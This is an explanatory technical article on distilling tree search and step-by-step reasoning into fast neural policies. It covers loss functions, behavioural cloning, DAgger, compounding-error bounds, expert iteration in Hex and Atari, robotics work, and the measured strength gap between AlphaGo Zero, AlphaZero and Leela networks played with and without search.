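# Distilling Slow Deliberation into Fast Learned Policies, and Where the Learned Policy Diverges

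## Teachers, students and the ways a copied policy can differ

Distillation trains one machine-learning system, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its most familiar form, the teacher is a large model, or a group of models whose outputs engineers average, and the student is a small model that costs less to run. But the teacher can also be a slow procedure. A Go program may search through thousands of continuations before playing a move, and a language model may write several pages of reasoning before answering. Engineers can record such a system's decisions and train a neural network to give the same ones in a single pass, or after much less writing.

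The network takes far less computation to run than the procedure it copies. The copy is rarely exact, and how much that matters depends on where the two differ. A game program that plays slightly worse than its teacher in every position is still useful, but a model that follows a safety rule on familiar requests and drops it on strange ones may not be.

*Deliberation* is computation done for a single decision at the time of that decision, such as tree search or written step-by-step reasoning. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Both the student network and the teacher, including its search, are policies. *Amortisation* means doing computation once, in training, so that each later decision needs little.

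A driver who uses a satnav is an example of all of these. The satnav deliberates before every trip by comparing many routes across the map. After following its directions for a year, the driver makes the usual trips from memory. The satnav is the teacher, the driver is the student, and the year of practice is the one-off effort that removes route-finding from later trips. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) uses a comparison with human psychology, in which tree search corresponds to slow, explicit reasoning and the network trained on its results corresponds to intuition.

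### What the student has to match

Write $p(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $q(a \mid s)$ for the student's. The usual training loss in that situation is the cross-entropy

$$L(s) = -\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\log q(a \mid s),$$

and training adjusts the network's weights to lower its average over many situations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is

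$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)} = L(s) - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, does not contain $q$ at all. Changing the student therefore moves both quantities by the same amount, and minimising one minimises the other. Suppose the teacher gives two moves 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.693, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.082. Even a perfect student would have a loss of 0.611 here, so a raw loss figure is a poor guide to how close a copy is.

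If the teacher only names one action $a^*$, the sum reduces to $-\log q(a^* \mid s)$, often called the log loss. *Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning on situations that the teacher itself met, with the teacher's action as the label. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can instead provide a probability for each move. It simulates many continuations of a game, most of them starting with the moves that look best so far, and the share of simulations that each move received can serve as $p$. From this *visit-count target*, the student can also learn when the choice was close.

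The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects which errors it penalizes most. With the teacher first, as above, the penalty is large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher does. Some work on language models, including *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), puts the student first. This penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts almost none, and the divergence is no longer equivalent to the cross-entropy above.

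None of this measures how well the student performs, and for games the customary measure of performance is Elo, a rating scale first devised for chess. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a 100-point lead, 76% with a 200-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead. Only rating differences matter, so a rating of 2,500 in one pool of players is not comparable with 2,500 in another. Elo also reduces a player's whole record to one number, so if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings fits the results. A high rating is then weak evidence of how a player will do against any particular opponent.

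### Four causes of difference

The simplest reason a student differs from its teacher is a shortage of capacity or data. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot store everything that a search works out for each position, and it has only a finite sample of the search's decisions to learn from. The *residual gap* is the student's resulting shortfall from its teacher on situations like those in training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) models this gap for language models by writing the student's loss as a function of the student's size, the amount of data and the teacher's own loss. An infinitely capable student would reach the teacher's loss, but a finite one can show a "capacity gap", in which making the teacher better eventually makes the student worse.

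A student can differ from its teacher even when it has the capacity to match it perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found this in image classifiers, whose predictions differed a good deal from their teacher's, and examined failed optimisation as the cause. Closer copying does not always help either. In the same study, adding synthetic images to the training set made the student agree with its teacher more often but score lower on the test. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement with the teacher and the student's performance, so the two need to be measured separately.

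A copied policy can also differ because the teacher had information that the student lacks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from the decisions of a planning algorithm. The planner had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each button press would do. The controller received 27,152 yes-or-no features describing the area around Mario and the last few moments of play. If two equally common situations have identical features, and the planner jumps in one and waits in the other, the student with the lowest cross-entropy gives each action a probability of one half, and more data only makes that estimate more precise.

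The Mario experiment also illustrates *off-distribution* inputs, meaning situations rare or absent in the training data. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its recorded play contained no example of Mario standing right against one. The cloned controller often ran up against an obstacle and stayed there. Its input contained enough information to detect the obstacle, and jumping is a simple response, so the failure came from the lack of training examples.

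*Optimisation pressure* is a process that selects for outcomes at odds with the copied behaviour, such as an opponent trained to win or later training on another reward. Suppose a game-playing student goes badly wrong in one position in a million. Hardly anyone would notice in ordinary play, but an opponent that is rewarded for winning and has enough practice games to find the fault will steer towards that position every time. The driver in the earlier example faces a milder form of this pressure when a new employer pays by the mile. The old route-finding habits are intact at first, but the pay now encourages longer routes. A low average error over natural situations, which is what most papers report, gives little protection in either case, because the opponent chooses the situations and the new reward changes the student.

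### Copying the answer or copying the reasoning

A student can copy the teacher's conclusions or learn to reason as the teacher does, much as a driver can memorise the turns of a route or learn to read a map. A network trained on the moves a search chose copies conclusions. Its training data leaves out the steps the search took to get from each position to a move, and the network does not search when it plays.

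Language models make the second kind of copying easy because the teacher's reasoning is text. Yang and colleagues used two Qwen3 models, a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion. The student first wrote its own solution to a mathematics problem. The teacher then shortened that solution, under instructions to add nothing new, and the researchers trained the student on the shortened text. After training, the student used up to 27.1% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on mathematical problems without losing accuracy. The amortisation is partial because the student still deliberates, though more briefly.

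A student that has learned only the teacher's conclusions has no way to work out a different one when a new case requires it. A student that has learned the habit of deliberating can in principle work it out, but it has to write hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which depends on those before it, so an early error can affect the rest.

### Compounding error

In a game, a drive or a written argument, each decision changes what comes next. This can lead to *compounding error*, in which a small mistake takes the student into situations the teacher never met, where it is more likely to make further mistakes that take it even further from the teacher's experience.

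Ross and colleagues state the classic bound for behavioural cloning. If a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher with probability $e$ in situations from the teacher's own runs, then the student's average total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most $T^2e$. The student stays on the teacher's path until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement in $T$ steps is at most $Te$. In the worst case, everything goes wrong for the rest of the task after that, which adds at most $T$ to the cost. Multiplying the two gives $T^2e$. With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, a student that agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time may disagree at least once in up to one run out of ten, and the bound on its average extra cost is 10 out of a possible 100.

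Things can really get about that bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts a sequence, each time using its own previous output as input. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac12,$$

which is what one gets if every slip flips the program from right to wrong, where it stays until another slip flips it back. For the same $T$ and $e$ this comes to about 4.7 mistakes. If the slips did not feed back into the input, there would be 0.1.

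Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). Like cloning, it starts by training a student on the teacher's runs. Then the student acts, the algorithm records the situations it gets into, and the teacher labels each one with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labeled situations to the old data, trains a new student on all of it, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the experimenter keeps the student that does best on validation runs. A program works well as the teacher because it can label any situation on demand. Anthony and colleagues, for example, used DAgger with tree search as the teacher in the board game Hex. *On-policy distillation* applies this idea to language models by having the teacher score situations that the student produced.

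If a student has error rate $e$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the teacher takes over afterwards. With $T = 100$, $e = 0.001$ and $u = 1$, the bound is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. Its $e$ refers to the situations the student reaches, which may be harder to get right than the teacher's. The full guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and it includes a term that the figure of 0.1 omits, though this term does not grow with $T$. Where mistakes cannot be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's advantage then disappears. Both figures are worst-case bounds that assume a fixed environment, so they do not cover an opponent that adapts after $e$ is measured.

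The experiments of Ross and colleagues fit the theory fairly well. In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, a cloned controller did not improve when trained on more laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In the Mario game, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the best DAgger controller travelled an average of about 3,030 units before dying, finishing or running out of time. The cloned controller stopped improving at a much shorter distance.

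It is less clear how close ordinary tasks come to the worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a middle range of difficulty, where plain cloning does not easily succeed but a solution is still feasible, and calls for more benchmarks in that range. For language models, *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst-case growth for a student trained only on teacher-written reasoning, with the number of reasoning steps in place of $T$.

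### When cloning escapes the horizon

The quadratic bound was standard wisdom for over a decade. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning with the log loss can avoid any dependence on the number of steps, the "horizon". For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the student's expected total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

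$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded teacher runs, $R$ the largest total reward a run can bring, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the student could in principle become. There is no $T$ in it. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.01$, about 15,300 runs guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of $R$, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

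This is consistent with the older result because it measures a different quantity, the share of runs in which the student departs from the teacher at least once. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means 0.1 errors per run on average. If each bad run contains one error, a tenth of runs are bad, and with a penalty of at most 100 per bad run, the bound is 10 again. If each bad run contains a hundred errors, only one run in a thousand is bad and the bound is 0.1. The $T^2e$ formula has to allow for the first case because $e$ is the same in both. The log loss summed over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it controls the share of bad runs directly.

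The assumptions carry a lot of weight:

- The set of possible students must contain the teacher exactly.
- The complexity of that set must not grow with the horizon. In practice this means that the student uses the same weights at every step, as most modern networks do.
- The total reward must stay bounded. If every step can bring a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than $T^2$.
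- The teacher must be deterministic for the bound in this form. With a teacher that acts at random, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of $n$, and if every step brings a reward the number of runs needed can again grow with $T^2$.

Foster and colleagues tested the claim by giving each student the same architecture as its teacher, which guarantees that the first assumption holds. Lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not significantly widen the gap in a simulated walking task or the Atari game BeamRider, and in BeamRider the gap narrowed. The gap did widen in a task of closing brackets in the right order, and it widened slightly in a small driving task. The researchers argue that longer versions of these last two tasks need a more complicated teacher, so the set of possible students has to grow too. Their measurements of the teachers' weights are consistent with this explanation.

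They also prove that, under the same assumptions, asking the teacher for labels on the student's own runs cannot improve on cloning in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that this result depends on measuring labeling effort in whole runs. When effort is measured per situation, a variant of DAgger that asks about one situation per round provably beats cloning, provided the teacher can recover from mistakes with little loss and a query takes not much more effort than a recorded example. On several simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, this variant matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

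These favorable results are also limited to discrete actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for continuous controls such as motor forces, a smooth, deterministic student's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. Board moves and text tokens are discrete, so this problem mostly concerns robotics.

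When the teacher deliberates, it is doubtful that the student can reproduce the teacher's policy exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it can't. The dependence on sequence length then returns, because even if some available student comes close to the teacher, log-loss training can pick one that is further away by a factor proportional to the length, with distance measured between the distributions of whole sequences. Any objective that adds up a loss for each step has this weakness, including those in DAgger-like methods. An estimator that avoids it exists in theory but is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues give two common cases where the student can't match the teacher: distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student, and copying a teacher that acts on privileged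 information. A single-pass network trained on a tree search is usually a weaker student, and the Mario controller had neither its planner's lookahead nor its view of the game's internal state.

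## Expert iteration in the game of Hex

Hex removes one of the Mario controller's two handicaps. Both players see the whole board, so a network given a Hex position has the same information as a search that starts from it, and lacks only the lookahead. The players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the north and south edges with an unbroken chain, White tries to connect west and east, and exactly one of them succeeds. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board for all their experiments with *expert iteration*. In this method, each student helps to build a stronger teacher for the next student.

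### How the search picks a move

MCTS needs only the rules of the game. It builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. For each move $a$ from a position $s$ in the tree, it stores $n(s,a)$, the number of simulations that took the move, and $r(s,a)$, the sum of their results, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The number of visits to the position itself is $n(s)$. Each simulation has four steps:

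1. From the root, the program moves down the tree, taking the highest-scoring move at every position.
2. When a move leads to a position outside the tree, the program adds that position.
3. It then plays random legal moves until the game ends.
4. It updates the counts and results of every move it took inside the tree.

The score in step 1 is

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

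The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is large for moves with few visits, and the constant $c$ sets its weight, which was 0.25 for the plain search in Hex. The search selects untried moves before any others.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 simulations have passed through it. Move A has 10 wins from 20 visits, B has 42 from 70, and C has 5 from 10. Their scores are 0.62, 0.66 and 0.67, so the next simulation tries C, although B has the highest win rate. If C loses, its score falls to 0.62 and the following simulation tries B. Over time, most visits go to the moves that keep winning. After 10,000 simulations, the usual number in the Hex experiments, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

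### The loop

A search like this learns nothing from one game to the next. Expert iteration stores its results in a network and then uses the network to direct later searches. One round goes as follows:

1. The current student plays games against itself, and the program samples positions from them.
2. The search examines each position and records a training target.
3. A new student learns to reproduce these targets.
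4. The new student becomes part of the search, which makes the search stronger for the next round.

AlphaGo Zero, which a later section covers, is an independently developed version of the same loop. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that the search improves decisions in individual situations and the student generalises those improvements to others. Without step 4, a loop that keeps the data from earlier rounds reduces to DAgger. The teacher then stays the same, and the student can become at most about as strong as the teacher.

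For step 4, Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to the search's score:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a) + w\,\frac{q(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1},$$

where $q(a \mid s)$ is the student's probability for the move and $w$ is a weight, which they set to 100. A move with a probability of 0.6 gets a bonus of 30 after one visit, 0.6 after 99 visits and 0.06 after 999. The student's opinion therefore dominates at the start and fades as results come in, so the search can correct a bad first guess. The researchers also sharpened the probabilities before using them. Their setting turns 0.6 against 0.3 into about 0.999 against 0.001, so in practice the search hears mostly about the student's favourite move.

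Later runs gave the network a second output that estimates who will win. The search averages this estimate with the results of its random playouts. Training this output well takes far more games than the slow search could play, so the researchers used games between copies of the student.

### Which target to copy

Anthony and colleagues compared two targets for the student: the move the search chose, and the visit-count target, here $n(s,a)/n(s)$ for each move. Both use a cross-entropy loss.

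Take the position above, with 20, 70 and 10 visits out of 100, and a student that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The visit-count loss, with natural logarithms, is

$$-(0.2\ln 0.6 + 0.7\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.18.$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the student gives the moves probabilities of exactly 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Training adjusts each move according to the difference between the student's probability and the target, here 0.4, −0.4 and 0, so it lowers A, raises B by as much and leaves C alone. The chosen-move loss starts out about the same, at 1.20, but the differences are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. Training therefore lowers C as well, and it keeps raising B toward a probability of 1, even though 30% of the simulations went to other moves.

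Training on visit counts also makes the penalty depend on how clear the choice was. If a student gives probability 0.9 to the second-best of two moves, its loss is 0.53 above the minimum when the search split its visits 51 to 49, and 1.99 above when the split was 95 to 5. With chosen-move targets, the excess is 2.30 in both cases, so the student uses as much of its limited capacity on near-ties as on moves that decide the game.

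The chosen move is an extreme case of a more general target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises each visit count to the power $1/\tau$ before converting the counts to shares, where $\tau$ is called the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the shares are proportional to the visit counts. At $\tau = 0.5$ the shares in the example become roughly 0.07, 0.91 and 0.02, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, B's share approaches 1.

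Copying the counts also has a drawback, because the student learns to give some probability to weak moves that the search visited only to try them out. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that, in chess networks, the cross-entropy heavily penalizes a network that settles on one move where the search spread its visits, so the network learns the search's exploration as well as its preference for strong moves. A student that samples moves from its probabilities will sometimes play moves that the search was only exploring. Anthony and colleagues avoided this in their tests by always playing the student's most likely move.

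### Move errors and playing strength

The first two students each trained on 100,000 search decisions, one to predict the move the search chose and the other to predict the search's visit counts. The chosen-move student's top-ranked move differed from the search's choice in 47.0% of positions, and the visit-count student's differed in 47.7%. Despite this slightly higher error, the visit-count student was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger in play, which means an expected score of about 57% against the other student.

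The researchers then continued with DAgger, adding three batches of 100,000 positions that the latest student had reached, taking one position from each game so that the examples would not be too alike. This gained another 120 Elo. The final student, playing without any search, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from.

That is 53.7%, and if the games were independent, two equal players would get a result this uneven fairly often by chance. The student had probably caught up with its teacher, but there is no good evidence that it was stronger. The 47.7% error rate is for the first visit-count student, so it can't be taken as how often the student that caught up disagreed with the search. The comparison between the first two students is cleaner and is enough to show that the rate of disagreement and the loss of strength are different measures. Many Hex positions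 have several moves of about the same value, and choosing a different one doesn't weaken play. Because its playouts are random, the search itself might not choose the same move twice in such positions.

The student was much more useful for guiding the search than for replacing it. A search that used the final student's bonus won 97% of its games against the plain search, a lead of about 600 Elo. The network made the search half as fast, but this slowdown matters little by comparison, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gives a win rate of only 56%. The guided search is much stronger than the student alone, so the next round of training can improve the student by having it imitate the search.

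Starting from this same student, expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE and learned them faster. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that trains a network directly on wins and losses. Later students, using one pass of the network, comfortably outperformed teachers from earlier in training that used thousands of simulations. A student can do this even if it falls a little short of its current teacher, as long as the teacher keeps improving.

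Anthony and colleagues also tested the final search against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. It has a hand-written theorem prover that rules out bad moves, while their own system had started from the rules alone. With 10,000 simulations a move, it won:

- 75.3% of games against MoHex with 10,000 simulations;
- 59.3% against MoHex with 100,000;
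- 55.6% against MoHex with four seconds a move and its endgame solver switched on.

MoHex took more than six times as long per move in the last two matches. The match against 100,000 simulations had 162 games, with each side playing Black once from every opening cell, and its result is unlikely to be luck. The 55.6% result would be weaker evidence over the same number of games. These figures measure the final teacher, which combines the network with search, so they don't show how well the student alone would have done against MoHex. MoHex 2.0, which was not available for testing, is about 250 Elo stronger than 1.0 on an 11×11 board.

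### A student that fell well short

The network was not certain to match the search. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, had used the same kind of search to train networks to play seven Atari games. The search took seconds to choose an action, while the networks took about a ten-thousandth of a second. One network learned from 800 complete games that the search had played. Another, trained with a form of DAgger, started from 200 such games and then played the rest itself in batches of 200.

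| Game | Search | Cloned student | DAgger student | DAgger student's share of search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 74% |
| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 215 | 53% |
| Enduro | 788 | 558 | 601 | 76% |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 | 90% |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 70% |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 670 | 28% |

All three players made a random move 5% of the time. Training the student on situations it had reached itself clearly helped in four games, so part of the gap came from the student drifting away from the situations reached during the search. This training made no difference in Space Invaders, which suggests that the gap there had another cause.

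One possible explanation is that the search had more information than the student. The search read the console's memory and could run the game forward exactly from there. That memory can include the seed for the game's random numbers, so the search could predict events that could not be predicted from the screen. The student received only the last four frames, in grayscale and at reduced resolution.

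The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much this mattered. The Hex students had a deeper network and trained on positions from separate games. The better version of them learned from the search's visit counts, while the Atari students learned the chosen action. Guo and colleagues also tried training the network to predict the search's value estimate for every action, which worked no better and in several games much worse. The Hex search was also fairly easy to match, since it evaluated positions by random play.

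Seaquest gives a large reward for collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the search could look ahead, so the search did not choose actions in order to save divers, and Guo and colleagues often saw the student pass them by too. Copying the search more faithfully would not have fixed this, but expert iteration might have, if the student's estimates had let the next search account for rewards beyond its lookahead.

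### Robots in 2026

Recent work has applied the loop to robotics, where there is no list of legal moves whose visits can be counted. Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, trained a robot arm to pack objects into a shelf. Each action is a grasp and a placement, both with a continuous position and angle. A policy network proposes actions, and a tree search tries them in a physics simulator, adding more proposals in the states it visits most. A second network, the value function, learns what fraction of the continuations after each action ended in success. After training, the robot uses neither the search nor the simulator, but some deliberation remains because the policy proposes a batch of actions and the value function picks one.

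The researchers trained one policy on every action that the simulated robot managed to carry out, and another only on actions from plans that packed every object. When they put each policy back into the search, the search succeeded 52.8% of the time with the first policy and 32.3% with the second. The argument for the broader training data resembles the one for visit counts, because the policy has to keep good options available and the search can use the value function to choose among them. The results are weak evidence for this, since the margins of error were ±38.9 and ±24.9 points. The broader dataset also had 8,655 examples against 1,868, so the amount of data could explain the whole difference.

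The policy on its own solved 13.3% of new shelf-packing tasks before any distillation, 20.0% after one round and 46.7% after two. The final system, in which the value function chose among the policy's proposals, solved 80.0%. There were only 15 test tasks, so the first round's gain amounts to one extra task. Each task took three to seven actions, one per object, so errors had few steps in which to compound.

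*FASTER* (Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where distillation did badly. The experiments used robot policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Such a policy does better if it generates several actions, eight in most of these experiments, and a value function picks the best, but this multiplies the computation. To avoid that, the researchers trained a new policy on the winning actions so that it would produce a good one the first time. It did substantially worse than their own method, which also selects at run time, but earlier. A small network rates the random starting points, and the policy turns only the highest-rated one into an action.

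Dong and colleagues blame the value function, which changes throughout training, so the distilled policy is always learning to copy outdated choices. They did not test this explanation separately, and it can't be the full explanation. Their own rating network learns from the same changing value function, and expert iteration in Hex also replaces its teacher every round, yet Anthony and colleagues saw no instability. Dong and colleagues also suggest that rating starting points is easier to learn than producing the best action, which seems more plausible. In a test on a robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, early selection needed about an eighth of the computation of generating and comparing eight actions. That is roughly the computation needed to generate one action, so even a perfect distilled policy could have saved little more.

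## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with and without their search

In Hex, a network playing without search matched a search that judged positions by random playouts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for full 19×19 Go, has a much stronger teacher because its search uses the network at every step and plays no random games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program learned from the rules alone and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi. Without search, these programs' ratings fall by about 2,000 Elo in Go and 600 to 700 in chess, even though every network in the series learned by copying a search.

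### One network with two outputs

The network receives the board and its recent history and produces two outputs. The *policy head* assigns a probability $q(a \mid s)$ to each move. The *value head* gives one number, $v(s)$, which estimates the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), so a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

The search follows the same steps as in Hex, but it scores each move by

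$$\bar v(s,a) + c\,q(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}.$$

The visit counts $n(s)$ and $n(s,a)$ mean the same as before, and $c$ is again a constant. The first term, $\bar v(s,a)$, is the average of the value head's estimates for the positions the search reached through that move. When a simulation arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it once. The program stores the policy head's probabilities for later simulations and includes the value estimate in the average for every move on the path.

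Suppose $c = 1$ and 100 simulations have passed through a position with three moves. Move A has a network probability of 0.6, 70 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 25 visits and an average value of 0.15, and move C has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average value of −0.05. The scores for A, B and C are 0.18, 0.27 and 0.12, so the next simulation follows B.

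The Hex search tried every legal move once before comparing them, but AlphaGo Zero's search can leave moves untried. It scores an untried move as an average value of 0 plus a bonus proportional to the network's probability for that move. If the best move's score has settled at 0.3, then after 1,600 simulations the search will try a new move only if its probability is above 0.0075. A strong move below that threshold gets no visits, and the next network learns to give it an even lower probability. To counter this, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the root probabilities during training games, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight.

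### What each head learns

For each position in the training games, the loss is

$$(z - v(s))^2 - \sum_a p(a \mid s)\log q(a \mid s) + k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, $p$ is the visit-count target, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The first term is new. If the value head gives 0.2 and the player wins, this term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The middle term is the same visit-count loss as in Hex. The last term discourages large weights to prevent overfitting, with a coefficient of $k = 0.0001$.

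The policy head learns to copy the search, while the value head learns to predict who won a game in which both sides searched before every move. $v(s)$ therefore estimates how a position turns out for players that search. Without search, the network might lose from a position that its value head correctly rates as winning. The value target is also noisy. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the best possible estimate for a position that the player wins 60% of the time is 0.2, and the squared error still averages 0.96.

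In training, the program played batches of 25,000 games against itself with 1,600 simulations per move, and the network learned from positions in the latest 500,000 games. A new version took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, with both using search.

Silver and colleagues also compared this design with two separate networks trained on the same fixed set of games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but better at predicting who would win, and it made the searching program about 600 Elo stronger. As with the Hex students, agreement on individual moves did not reliably indicate playing strength.

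### The gap in Go

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it in a tournament where each program had five seconds per move. They included a player that always played the policy head's most probable move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
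| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 2,130 points. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. That rate is too low to measure by playing the two against each other, so the gap has to be estimated from results against programs of intermediate strength.

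The network alone is still a strong player. Choosing each move in a single pass, it has an expected score of 37% under the formula against AlphaGo Fan. That program ran its own search on 176 graphics processors and had beaten a professional two years earlier.

The 2,130-point gap in the table overstates how far the network fell short of the search it was trained to copy. Each search took about 0.4 seconds in the training games but was allowed five seconds in the tournament, so part of the gap comes from the extra search time. Silver and colleagues don't report a rating for the network against the 0.4-second search.

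### The gap in chess

For chess, the comparison used a smaller, fixed amount of search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that reproduced AlphaZero's method for chess. They entered each program in three forms: one played the move its policy head ranked highest, one used only the value head, and one searched with 400 simulations per move. They also tested all three forms on 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves.

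| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head | 1,777 ± 25 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head | 1,992 ± 19 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 ± 16 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head | 2,292 ± 16 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | 2,418 ± 16 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 ± 20 | 99.6% |

AlphaZero is rated 693 Elo points higher with search than when it plays from its policy head alone, and Leela is rated 566 points higher. Given these gaps, the policy head's expected score against the same system with search is about 2% for AlphaZero and 4% for Leela.

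The players that use the value head are in between. They deliberate a little, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This takes some 20 to 30 passes of the network and amounts to looking one move ahead. It recovers 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566. The players rank in the same order on the puzzles. Puzzles often require a precise sequence of moves, so lookahead should help most in such positions, and AlphaZero's policy head fails on nearly half of them.

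Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between different engines, which vary in their training and in whether they receive the history of the game. Comparing one engine with and without search is safer because the network is the same, but the size of the gap still depends on the opponents. When Leela played other bots on Lichess, the policy head had a rating of 2,224 and the 400-simulation version 2,620, a difference of 396 rather than 566. One also cannot conclude from the two tables that search matters three times as much in Go as in chess, because the Go program had five seconds per move instead of 400 simulations, and chess has many draws, which keep ratings closer together.

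The Leela network in this tournament was T82. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, though its architecture was unpublished at the time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) instead identifies it as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and confirms that Leela's two heads learn from visit counts and game results, as AlphaGo Zero's do.

Leela's developers have since improved the network. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a transformer with 243 million parameters on 500 million games from an earlier Leela run, in which a smaller transformer had searched 600 positions per move. Without search, the new network's policy head reached 2,347 ± 10 and solved 93.5% of the puzzles, while its value head reached 2,385 ± 10 and solved 97.6%. The two heads are only 38 points apart, compared with 126 for T82, so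 the policy head seems to have learned most of what one move of lookahead provides.

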